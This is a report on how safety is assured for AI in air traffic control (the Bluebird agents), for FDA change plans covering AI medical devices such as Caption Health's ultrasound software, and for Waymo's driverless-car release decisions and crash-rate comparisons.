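Hawk improved after its developers read the assessor's comments. In January, three aircraft missed their agreed exit levels. By August none did, and Hawk was identifying conflicts earlier. However, Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones twice, and its developers knew from the reports where it had gone wrong the first time. The changes were general enough to help in other traffic, but results from three new exercises would have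 been better evidence.

The project has built five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but has published examination results only for Hawk and Falcon. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, states as fact that a learned agent has completed Machine Basic Training, and presents a trial of that agent with live traffic as a future scenario. No published result supports the claim that the agent passed, and the case later raises the question of whether it should take the examination at all.

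### Why a pass would mean less for an agent

Carvell and colleagues present the test as a realistic measure of progress. If a later version of Hawk passes, it would be easy to go further and argue that the agent would control traffic safely, because people who pass this examination go on to do so. Carvell and colleagues do not make that argument, which depends on several premises.

It assumes that the marks measure the tested skills. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the instructors agreed with each other and the simulator closely copied the college's.

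It also assumes that three exercises can represent all the others. Three are too few to show this statistically, because a faultless result on them is compatible with failure in up to 63% of similar exercises. Colleges accept so few because an examiner who watches a person solve three problems methodically can reasonably infer that the person understands the method. Engineers can read Hawk's rules and check whether they apply more widely, but they cannot do this with a neural network, so the assumption is much weaker for a learned agent.

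The weakest premise concerns abilities that nobody tests, such as noticing that something on the screen looks wrong, realising that you are confused, and asking a colleague for help. The course's designers could take much of this for granted because almost every trainee arrives with these abilities. An agent has them only if developers build them in or it happens to learn them, and it can get full marks without any of them. Carvell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which language models took American medical and legal examinations. No state licensed GPT-4 to practise law after it passed the bar exam.

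Finally, even human trainees who pass the examination are not yet qualified to work alone. They go on to advanced courses and then to live traffic with an instructor beside them. These later stages can reveal weaknesses that the first examination missed, but Bluebird has not yet adapted them for agents.

Unlike a trainee, the agent doesn't get tired or bored, and engineers can test it on the same situation thousands of times. These advantages do not make up for the abilities it lacks.

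### A fault that the examination would miss

Suppose a fault stops position updates for one aircraft for 45 seconds, and the agent carries on using the last position it received. At 480 knots, the aircraft flies six nautical miles in that time, towards another aircraft that needs to climb through its level. The agent calculates that the two are eight miles apart and clears the climb, but they are really two miles apart, less than half the minimum separation.

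A person might see that one symbol had stopped moving and ask the pilot for the aircraft's position. The simulator used in the examination provides clean, complete data, so an agent that never checks the age of its data would score the same as one that always does. Comparing each update's timestamp with a clock would solve this particular problem, but passing the examination would not show whether anyone had added that check.

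On 8 September 2026, a defect in NATS's older, conventional software corrupted live flight data, according to Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*. The fault could occur only within a window of about one millisecond. NATS (2026) reports that it restricted traffic to keep aircraft safe, and that the incident delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. No AI agent was involved, but one working that day would have needed a way to recognise that it could no longer rely on its data.

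### Running the agent millions of times

One reply is that developers can run more than three exercises. BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so half an hour of traffic takes 36 seconds. At that speed, one computer could complete the 2,995 runs without a failure needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in about 30 hours.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 sessions would be far too high for real use. London's area control centre typically has between five and 15 sectors open. If agents ran ten sectors around the clock, they would work 480 half-hour sessions a day and fail about once every two days. With 1,000 computers, developers could show that the failure rate was below one in ten million in under two weeks if the agent could run 50 times faster than real time, but the agent that Cannon describes had trouble keeping up with real time.

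Instructors cannot watch millions of runs, so software would have to mark them. BluebirdDT counts losses of separation and has indicators of whether the agent ensured separation, but Pepper and colleagues accept that such measures do not fully capture good controlling. The team could have instructors grade a sample of the runs and check how often the automatic marks agree with theirs.

The simulated aircraft also have to behave like real ones. Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real Boeing 737-800s took to finish descending. When the two groups differed most, the shares that had finished were about 16 percentage points apart. Regulators have not decided how close the match needs to be.

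Even millions of successes may not include the case that causes a failure. In August 2023, NATS's flight-planning software shut down because of a data problem that had not occurred in 15 million earlier flight paths (Bovenizer, 2023, *Report reveals cause of UK’s air traffic control outage*). The software had mixed up two places about 4,000 nautical miles apart (Air Freight News, *UK air-traffic software misread spots on map to cause outage*). By the rule of three, 15 million flight paths without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in five million. NATS handles about 2.5 million flights a year, so that record was compatible with a failure every two years.

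### Looking for faults that people rarely have

Developers can search for such cases. They could freeze one aircraft's position, delay a flight plan or give two aircraft similar call signs. BluebirdDT can already make a simulated pilot misinterpret a clearance. A tester could also force the agent to give one instruction at a time. If each instruction takes ten seconds over the radio, the fifth aircraft in a queue flies more than five miles in the 40 seconds before its instruction begins. A plan that works when all five aircraft receive their instructions at once might then fail.

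These tests directly address the weakest premise, and each takes little effort to repeat after the agent changes. They resemble the Catapult's tests of a language-model robot, which did much worse on unusual commands than on ordinary ones. However, they cover only the situations that testers think of. Researchers still have to set up radio failures and losses of cabin pressure by hand, although the project plans to automate this and has used language models to turn written descriptions into scenarios.

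### Trials alongside licensed controllers

Live data would expose the agent to faults that nobody had thought to simulate. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe a trial planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive data on real flights from the control centre but send nothing back, so it could not affect those flights. The agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

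This "shadow" trial would be a good test of how the agent handles imperfect data, but a weaker test of how well it controls aircraft. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller left alone, the digital copy and the real aircraft follow different paths, and the result depends on the simulator again.

In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled one London sector while human controllers handled the one above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no scores. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) still described Bluebird as research into tools that might support controllers. The company's news headlines through November 2026 include another award for the project but no result from a shadow trial.

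The next step could be a trial like the hypothetical one in the teaching case. An agent whose software no longer changes would recommend clearances in one sector, and a licensed controller would accept, alter or reject each one before speaking to the pilot. A safety officer would watch, and the system would record every recommendation and response. The controller would supply the abilities that the agent lacks, much as an instructor does for a trainee.

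That protection depends on the controller staying alert, and according to the teaching case, controllers may come to rely on the agent too much, a risk that engine inspectors and pilots also face with their systems. Controllers may also have little time to respond. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 miles a minute, so if they start 40 miles apart, they will be closer than the five-mile minimum in just over two minutes. Planting errors would test whether controllers stay alert, as it would for inspectors using the borescope, but NATS would also need to time how quickly controllers respond.

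### What live use would require

Before an agent advised on real traffic, it would at least have to pass exercises that its developers knew nothing about. NATS would then need results from the fault tests and results for the actual sector with realistic variation in weather and aircraft performance. It would also need a hazard analysis that sets an acceptable rate of unsafe recommendations, evidence that controllers catch enough of those recommendations, a monitor that withdraws the agent when its data are unreliable, and someone with the authority to stop the trial.

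All of this would belong in a safety case for the agent and the people working with it. The project has so far built an assurance case only for the accuracy of its simulator. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether simulators and agents should be assured separately or together. The CAA has no established route for approving a learned agent in this role.

An agent that worked alone would also have to handle radio conversations, negotiate with neighbouring sectors and deal with emergencies, and it would need a backup that could take over a busy sector within seconds. The Turing Institute expects regulation of such a system to take a very long time. The project therefore plans to develop an independent agent as far as it can, then look for more realistic uses in supporting controllers.

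## A medical device maker's plan for changing its model after approval

A clinical trial shows how one version of a model performed. Once the product is on sale, the maker collects scans from more hospitals, finds patients on whom the model does badly and wants to retrain it. The new version may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

In the United States, a maker must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed its own application, a maker might leave a known weakness in place for months. To avoid this, the FDA lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes later without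 applying again.

According to *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (PR Urgent, 2026), a vendor's press release, the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year. The total does not show how many of these devices have a change plan, or how any of them performed after an update.

### What the FDA reviews in advance

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 version, which describes them in detail.

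The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often updates will come, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, because reviewers cannot judge a test for a change that the maker has not defined.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker must set the pass marks before it has any results. The FDA expects the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different hospitals.

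The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks. For example, retraining on scans from one new hospital could make a model worse at other hospitals, so the maker might promise to test each new version on patients from several of them.

FDA reviewers approve the plan once. From then on, the maker's own staff review, approve and record each update under the firm's quality system, and the FDA does not see the results before release. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, the FDA expects a summary of the updates so far but does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate.

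### Changes that need a new application

A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind, support for new scanner models, or better performance for a particular group within the authorised population. It must keep the device within its intended use and usually within its "indications", which include the patients it is for. A maker whose software is for adults would therefore normally have to apply again before selling it for children.

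A listed change also falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol, such as by releasing a version that missed a pass mark. This would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. A maker does not break any rule by deciding not to release an update.

The guidance does not rule out models that keep learning automatically while in use, but it suggests that makers set firm limits on these updates and discuss them with the FDA early.

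### Nurses, heart scans and Caption Guidance

Caption Guidance, from the American company Caption Health, is software that guides medical staff through an ultrasound scan of the heart. The quality of a scan depends heavily on how the operator holds the probe, which takes a long time to learn. The software analyses the live picture, suggests how to move the probe and records a clip automatically when the image is good enough. A qualified professional then interprets the images. According to DiMe's *Caption Health's Regulatory Journey*, the firm demonstrated the software to FDA staff in person.

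The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, together with a change plan. Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main study. Eight nurses with no scanning experience each scanned 30 patients with the software's help, recording ten standard views of each heart. A trained sonographer then scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without the software. Five cardiologists, who did not know one another's assessments, judged whether each scan was good enough to assess particular features.

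| What the cardiologists needed to assess | Nurses' scans that were good enough |
|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber | 98.8% |
| How well the left ventricle pumps | 98.8% |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% |
| Size of the vein that returns blood from the lower body | 57.5% |

The first four were the study's main measures, and all met the targets set beforehand. For these, the cardiologists reached the same conclusion from the nurse's scan as from the sonographer's in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases. The nurses did less well when the task required precise images. An older program from the same firm, which measures how well the heart pumps, could produce a figure from 85.1% of the sonographers' scans but only 65.5% of the nurses'.

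This is good evidence that briefly trained nurses using the software can collect images for a quick assessment. No nurses scanned without the software, so the study does not show how much of the result came from the software and how much from the training. The results also apply only to one version of the software on one model of ultrasound machine.

The two-paragraph passage on the change plan mentions "future algorithm improvements" without listing them, and says that the firm has specified pass marks without giving any. It does say that updates would undergo laboratory tests and "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing", so an updated version would not have to repeat the nurse study. This matters because the software works only if the person holding the probe follows its advice. A laboratory test can show that "rotate the probe" is the right advice, but not that a beginner will understand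 it and do it correctly.

Two months later, Caption Health wanted to release an improved version with extra guidance and a better quality meter. It submitted a new application instead of relying on the plan. According to the Innolitics copy of that application, the firm tested the new version with 25 users, 16 of them beginners, and found no critical-task errors that were likely to injure a patient. The FDA cleared the new version within two days.

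The firm has since enlarged the plan twice. In July 2020 it submitted unchanged software with a revised plan, which the FDA cleared that September. Under this plan, the firm would fix every model before release and allow no learning in the field, as the Innolitics copy of the clearance records. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a broader version that covers five kinds of change:

- retraining or modifying the main algorithms
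- guidance for additional views of the heart
- adjusting thresholds and other settings in the software
- new kinds of advice, such as how the patient should lie or breathe
- support for more screen sizes, including mobile devices, and changes to the display

The 2025 plan also added two tests that the September 2020 plan lacked. One checks how an updated version performs when its intended users, including beginners, operate it, and the other checks whether they can still complete critical tasks. For more than four years, the firm's authorised plan for changing a product designed for beginners had included no dedicated test of the changed product on beginners. The new tests are an improvement, although the public summary doesn't make clear whether simple retraining triggers the performance test with beginners. The summary also doesn't mention any update released under the earlier plans.

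These dates cast some doubt on the argument that new applications are too slow. The FDA took two days to review the improved software, 63 days to review the first revision of the plan and 30 days to review the second. But those figures exclude the time the firm spent preparing each application, and two of the three applications changed only the plan.

### Published limits for measuring heart function

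Caption Health's other product has a fuller public record. This product estimates ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that each heartbeat pumps out. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four planned changes: training on more data, using additional views, improving how the software runs the algorithms, and making it faster.

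The summary also gives pass marks. The main one limits the typical difference between the software's estimate and an expert's to 9.2 percentage points, measured by root mean square deviation, which gives extra weight to large errors. Any new view used alone must have an error below 11.024 points. In a study of 186 patients from three American hospitals, the original software had an error of 7.21 points (95% confidence interval 6.62 to 7.74).

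The gap between 7.21 and 9.2 leaves room for the software to get worse. Suppose the error was 7.21 points for every group, and an update raised it to 11 for the 54 patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30. If nothing changed for the other 132, the overall error would be

√[(132 × 7.21² + 54 × 11²) / 186] ≈ 8.5 points.

This would probably pass if the uncertainty were the same as in the original study. The FDA lists only the "key" criteria, so a reader outside the firm cannot tell whether the full plan also sets a limit for each group or forbids updates that are worse than their predecessors.

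The FDA reports no statistically significant differences between groups of patients or types of scanner in the original study. That is weak reassurance for some groups, because only two of the 186 patients had been scanned on one of the machines and only four on another. Samples that small would rarely reveal even a serious problem.

In June, the FDA (2026) published an order that makes this kind of software, with its change plan, a formal device category. Makers must document their planned changes and the risks, and include current performance and a version history in the product's labelling.

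### An update that improves the average

Suppose a firm sells software that estimates ejection fraction, and its authorised plan allows retraining on new scans. The firm counts an estimate as acceptable if it is within ten percentage points of an expert's. On a fixed test set, a new version must give acceptable estimates for at least 90% of all patients and at least 85% of those in each patient group.

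The firm adds 30,000 scans to its training data. Most come from clinics with few obese patients, whose hearts are often harder to image. The firm then runs the old and new versions of the model on scans from the same 2,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | Limit | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 90% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| BMI below 30 | 1,600 | 85% | 92% | 95% |
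| BMI 30 or above | 400 | 85% | 88% | 83% |

The new version gives acceptable estimates for 28 more patients than the old one. The number rose by 48 among patients with a lower BMI but fell by 20 among those with a higher BMI, which takes the higher-BMI group below its limit.

The engineers compare the two versions patient by patient to check whether the decline could be due to chance. In the higher-BMI group, the new version got 15 patients right that the old one got wrong, and 35 wrong that the old one got right. If the two versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the decline is probably real. Had the group included only 40 patients, a score of about 83% would have been compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 91%, a range too wide for the limit to mean much.

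Under the plan, the firm cannot release this version. It can keep selling the old one, or collect more scans of obese patients and retrain the model. It could also ask the FDA to authorise the new version only for patients with a BMI below 30, but that would change the device's indications and require a new application. Without the separate limits, the firm could have released the update and accurately described it as an improvement.

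### Worn-out test sets and small losses

Suppose the firm retrains and tries again on the same 2,000 patients. Each attempt gives a poor model another chance to pass by luck. If a version's true rate for the higher-BMI group is 82%, it has about a 7% chance of reaching 85% on 400 patients. If the firm tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

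1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

In practice, luck would help somewhat less, because all ten versions are tested on the same patients and their results would not be independent. But engineers also study the failures and adjust the next version to fix them, so after a few rounds the model may suit those 400 people better than it suits obese patients in general. Rolls-Royce can use the same flights indefinitely in its known-answer test because that test checks only that a calculation has not changed, whereas the device maker's test has to predict how the model will do on new patients.

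Caption Health's plan for its ejection fraction software limits how many times the firm may use a test set for the same purpose and requires a minimum share of new data. The FDA has not published either number. A limit of two uses would protect against overfitting to the test set much better than a limit of 20. Adding new patients makes it harder to compare versions of the software, since a higher score may only mean that the new patients were easier to scan. A firm can avoid this by running the old and new versions on each new test set.

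Small losses can also add up. If a plan lets each version be up to one point worse than the last, the software could lose five points over five updates and still pass every time. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this. American law already requires something similar of competitors. A firm seeking clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a change plan must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, competitors can use that version for comparison.

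Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance required to pass them, but makers can leave out trade secrets. The 2025 summary for Caption Health's coaching software lists the tests but not the pass marks. Publishing a pass mark, like publishing an error rate for Rolls-Royce's engine software, would reveal few secrets. Hospitals need the pass marks to know how much worse the product could become without anyone breaking a rule.

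### Automatic checks before release

A firm that updates its model often can build these checks into its development pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that takes a new version from training to release. Engineers write the plan's limits as rules that a computer can evaluate. The pipeline runs the tests, compares the results with the rules and blocks any version that fails or whose training data it cannot trace. It also records the data sources, training settings and results as evidence. In the invented example, the pipeline would have automatically blocked the release because of the 83% result, despite the better average.

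Such a check can enforce only the limits that people have written. If the plan had set no limit for obese patients, the pipeline would have approved the update. Someone under pressure might also relax a limit after seeing a bad result. The FDA makes this harder by recording the plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter, and it generally requires a new application to change the plan.

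Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of pipelines with checks, records and monitoring of this kind. Many propose a design or build a prototype, but fewer test one in realistic production. The systems also rarely connect problems found in use with the records of how the model was made and the people responsible for it. The two reviewers' initial agreement on which full texts qualified was only 0.28, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so another team might have chosen a different set. Even so, the review gives firms little reason to assume that an automated pipeline will catch a harmful update.

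### Finding problems after release

No test set includes every hospital, so some faults will appear only in use. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model can become less accurate when its input data change while the computer running it shows no sign of trouble. The deployment stage of AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case, includes a monitoring plan. The FDA's guidance recommends monitoring plans "as applicable", but the special conditions for Caption Health's ejection fraction software do not explicitly require one.

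Makers must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. This reporting works best when the harm is obvious. If an update made the images nurses take slightly worse, doctors might order more repeat scans without anyone connecting them to the software or filing a report.

Some warning signs would be easy to collect. The ejection fraction software gives no estimate when the images are too poor, and clinicians can edit or reject the estimates it does give. The firm could count how often each of these happens for each software version, hospital and group of patients. A sudden rise after an update would show engineers where to look for a problem, and they could then have experts measure a sample of the scans again. The rise alone would not prove that the new version was worse, since a hospital might have bought a different scanner in the same week.

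Caption Health promises to tell customers about each update, ask them to install it and follow up until they have. This prevents hospitals from running old versions with known faults, but it would also spread a bad update quickly. The firm could limit the damage by releasing each version to a few hospitals first and keeping the previous one ready to restore.

Regulators are still working on these questions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on software change plans that is meant to align national rules, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

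The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. It supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On that basis, software that can order treatment would need stronger evidence than a tool that only gives patients information.

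## How Waymo decides that a driverless car is ready for release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, needs no federal approval before it puts new driving software on American roads, whereas a medical device maker needs the FDA to authorise its change plan. States such as California issue permits for driverless services, but Waymo itself decides whether each release is safe enough. It has published a good deal about how it decides.

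### The safety framework and the safety case

Waymo's stated goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in car industry standards and US law. This definition allows some residual risk, so somebody has to decide how much is reasonable.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes three tools for deciding whether a driverless car is ready for release. The Safety Framework, first published in 2020, is the set of methods and committees that staff use to judge a release. In the safety case, Waymo explains the Framework and looks for weaknesses in it. Waymo then uses crash data from the road to check whether its safety predictions were right. It repeats the review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

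To reduce confirmation bias, Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who designed and run the Framework. The Framework's experts check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work at Waymo.

### Twelve criteria for a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out the twelve criteria that the company applies and offer them as a model for other companies.

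| Criterion | What Waymo's reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards of the vehicle, its driving and the service, and verified the measures against them |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily someone could exploit each known weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test, and the risk from any that has not |
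| 4. Collision avoidance | How the software handles simulated emergencies that other road users cause |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human rate |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| 7. Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | All results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
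| 9. High severity | Foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have rated each serious bug by its worst plausible outcome and dealt with it |
| 11. Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" within a time limit |
| 12. Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service and can suspend some or all of them |

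The collision avoidance criterion compares the software with a model of an attentive, sober driver who is already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff assemble a set of conflicts for the operating domain, run the candidate software through each in simulation, and record whether it crashes and whether anyone would be seriously hurt. Staff also report how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new.

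Waymo grades the scenarios in groups. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios in which another car cuts in. The candidate avoids six crashes that the model driver would have had, but has two that the model driver would have avoided. Overall it has four fewer crashes, so it may pass, even though the two new crashes could share a cause that deserves attention. Favarò and colleagues say the minimum score varies between groups, so at least a good result with cars can't offset a bad one with pedestrians.

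Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real crashes with simulated ones. If a staff driver takes over to avoid a cyclist, for example, engineers can simulate what the software would have done otherwise. Reviewers compare the resulting rate with that of human drivers, check whether it has worsened since earlier releases and consider how confident they can be in any difference.

Waymo's assessment of compliance with traffic law has three parts. Staff turn each law into testable requirements, the software must reach a minimum score in set scenarios, and the predicted rate of violations must meet a target. Waymo can express that rate per mile or per encounter. The choice matters for rare situations, because a car that fails at every tenth stopped school bus would still have very few violations per million miles.

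Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That is a reason not to propose targets for everyone, but Waymo could still publish its own. Without them, an outsider cannot tell how demanding any of the twelve criteria is.

### Evidence before release

Waymo's hazard analysis covers malfunctions, designs that work as intended but are not good enough, incomplete specifications, and foreseeable misuse. Engineers estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then add protection wherever the risk exceeds a target.

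*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the three basic types of testing. On a closed course, staff can stage a dangerous event, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van, without putting anyone at risk. On public roads, trained staff sit behind the wheel and can take over. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by late 2020, mostly with these staff on board. These drives can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, but serious ones are rare.

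Waymo also re-created fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. On its safety data page, Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, since software that does not speed or drink will not start a crash that depended on either. The second is more informative because the other driver still creates the danger. But all of the crashes began with human mistakes, so the study cannot identify crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

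### Checking the simulator

Simulated results are useful only if the real car would have behaved in much the same way. Engineers can check this by repeating a closed-course test in the simulator and comparing the car's path, speed and braking. Suppose in 50 such comparisons the simulated car never stops more than half a metre further from a test dummy than the real car does. The engineers could then treat any simulated miss of less than half a metre as a collision. If all 50 tests took place on dry roads, the engineers would need tests on wet roads before relying on the simulator for rain.

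Other road users are harder to simulate. If the new software brakes where the old software kept going, a recorded car behind will drive through the simulated Waymo car, because its recorded path cannot change. Engineers have to replace the recording with a model of a human driver and check the model's reaction times against those of real drivers.

Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) say in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that monitoring after release reveals whether the car meets the measures its approval relied on. If the simulator predicts two minor crashes per million miles and the fleet has four, something is wrong with the simulator or its inputs. This check works well for minor crashes but slowly for fatal ones. Favarò and colleagues do not report how close past predictions came to results on the road, which would be the most useful evidence for trusting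 the next prediction.

### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate release. A Safety Framework Steering Committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and approves the release afterward. Setting the targets first makes it harder to excuse a bad result, as it does in the FDA's change plans.

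Unlike those plans, Waymo's process does not automatically block a release that misses a target. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, and that none of the criteria formally outranks the others. The Board makes an overall judgement. A single event can still stop a release or restrict cars already in service, and Favarò and colleagues say both have happened.

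The Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, introduce the software to a few cars at first, cap the miles the fleet may drive, or allow more miles in cities where the evidence is better. A cap limits how many people a hidden fault could injure before staff notice it, but the risk per mile stays the same, so a pedestrian who meets one of the cars is no safer.

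This flexibility has a reasonable basis, since twelve imperfect measures will sometimes disagree. A rigid rule could block an update that fixes a dangerous fault but makes the car slightly slower to pull away. But flexibility also allows strong results on crashes to outweigh weak results on another measure, and an outsider cannot see when that has happened.

### Why road testing cannot settle the matter in advance

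An obvious alternative would be to drive until the fatality rate is known. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Taking 1.09, at the bottom of that range, the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the software is no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year with unchanged software, would need more than 27 years. Showing that the software was twice as safe as people would take 550 million miles.

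By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is close to the required distance, but the cars drove it under many software versions and after the company had released them to the public. Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Evidence from the road therefore comes too late for the first decision to release a car, which has to depend on the simulations, hazard analysis and staff driving.

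### Waymo's crash record

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

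Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The table compares the crashes its cars had with the number expected at the human rate. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact, so the full uncertainty is somewhat wider.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
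| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer | 94% to 98% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer | 36% to 58% fewer |
| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | 31% fewer | 68% fewer to 31% more |

The reduction in injuries is too large to be due to chance. Head-on crashes are still too rare to judge, as are serious injuries in some individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious injuries in Atlanta, but at the human rate its cars would have had only about two there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

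The serious-injury count also depends on police reports. If Waymo cannot get one in time, it records the outcome as unknown.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Many of the objections concern the human benchmark, which is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver. The average is the right benchmark for estimating the cars' effect on road safety, but beating it doesn't show that they match a careful taxi driver.

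Two studies used other benchmarks. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's crashes per mile in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was lower, although it had only about a million driverless miles there. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment.

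Critics also complain that Waymo's employees wrote most of the research. But anyone can download the company's crash lists and mileage, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has done its own study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars from several companies. Because companies must report scrapes that a driver would ignore, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% were, or might be, serious enough to report.

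On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the gap. Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, Waymo's rate gives about 64 crashes and the human rate about 203, so the researchers would have had to dismiss about 140 reportable Waymo crashes by mistake to produce the difference.

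The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how the cars will perform in a new city.

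The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo either. It uses the company's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. Its results are consistent with the earlier findings on intersections, but this method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

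Critics also point out that Waymo's cars and human drivers use different roads at different times. Waymo excludes freeway driving from both the Waymo and human data, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most. The main comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. In July 2026, Waymo (2026) announced two further peer-reviewed studies on the effects of time and location.

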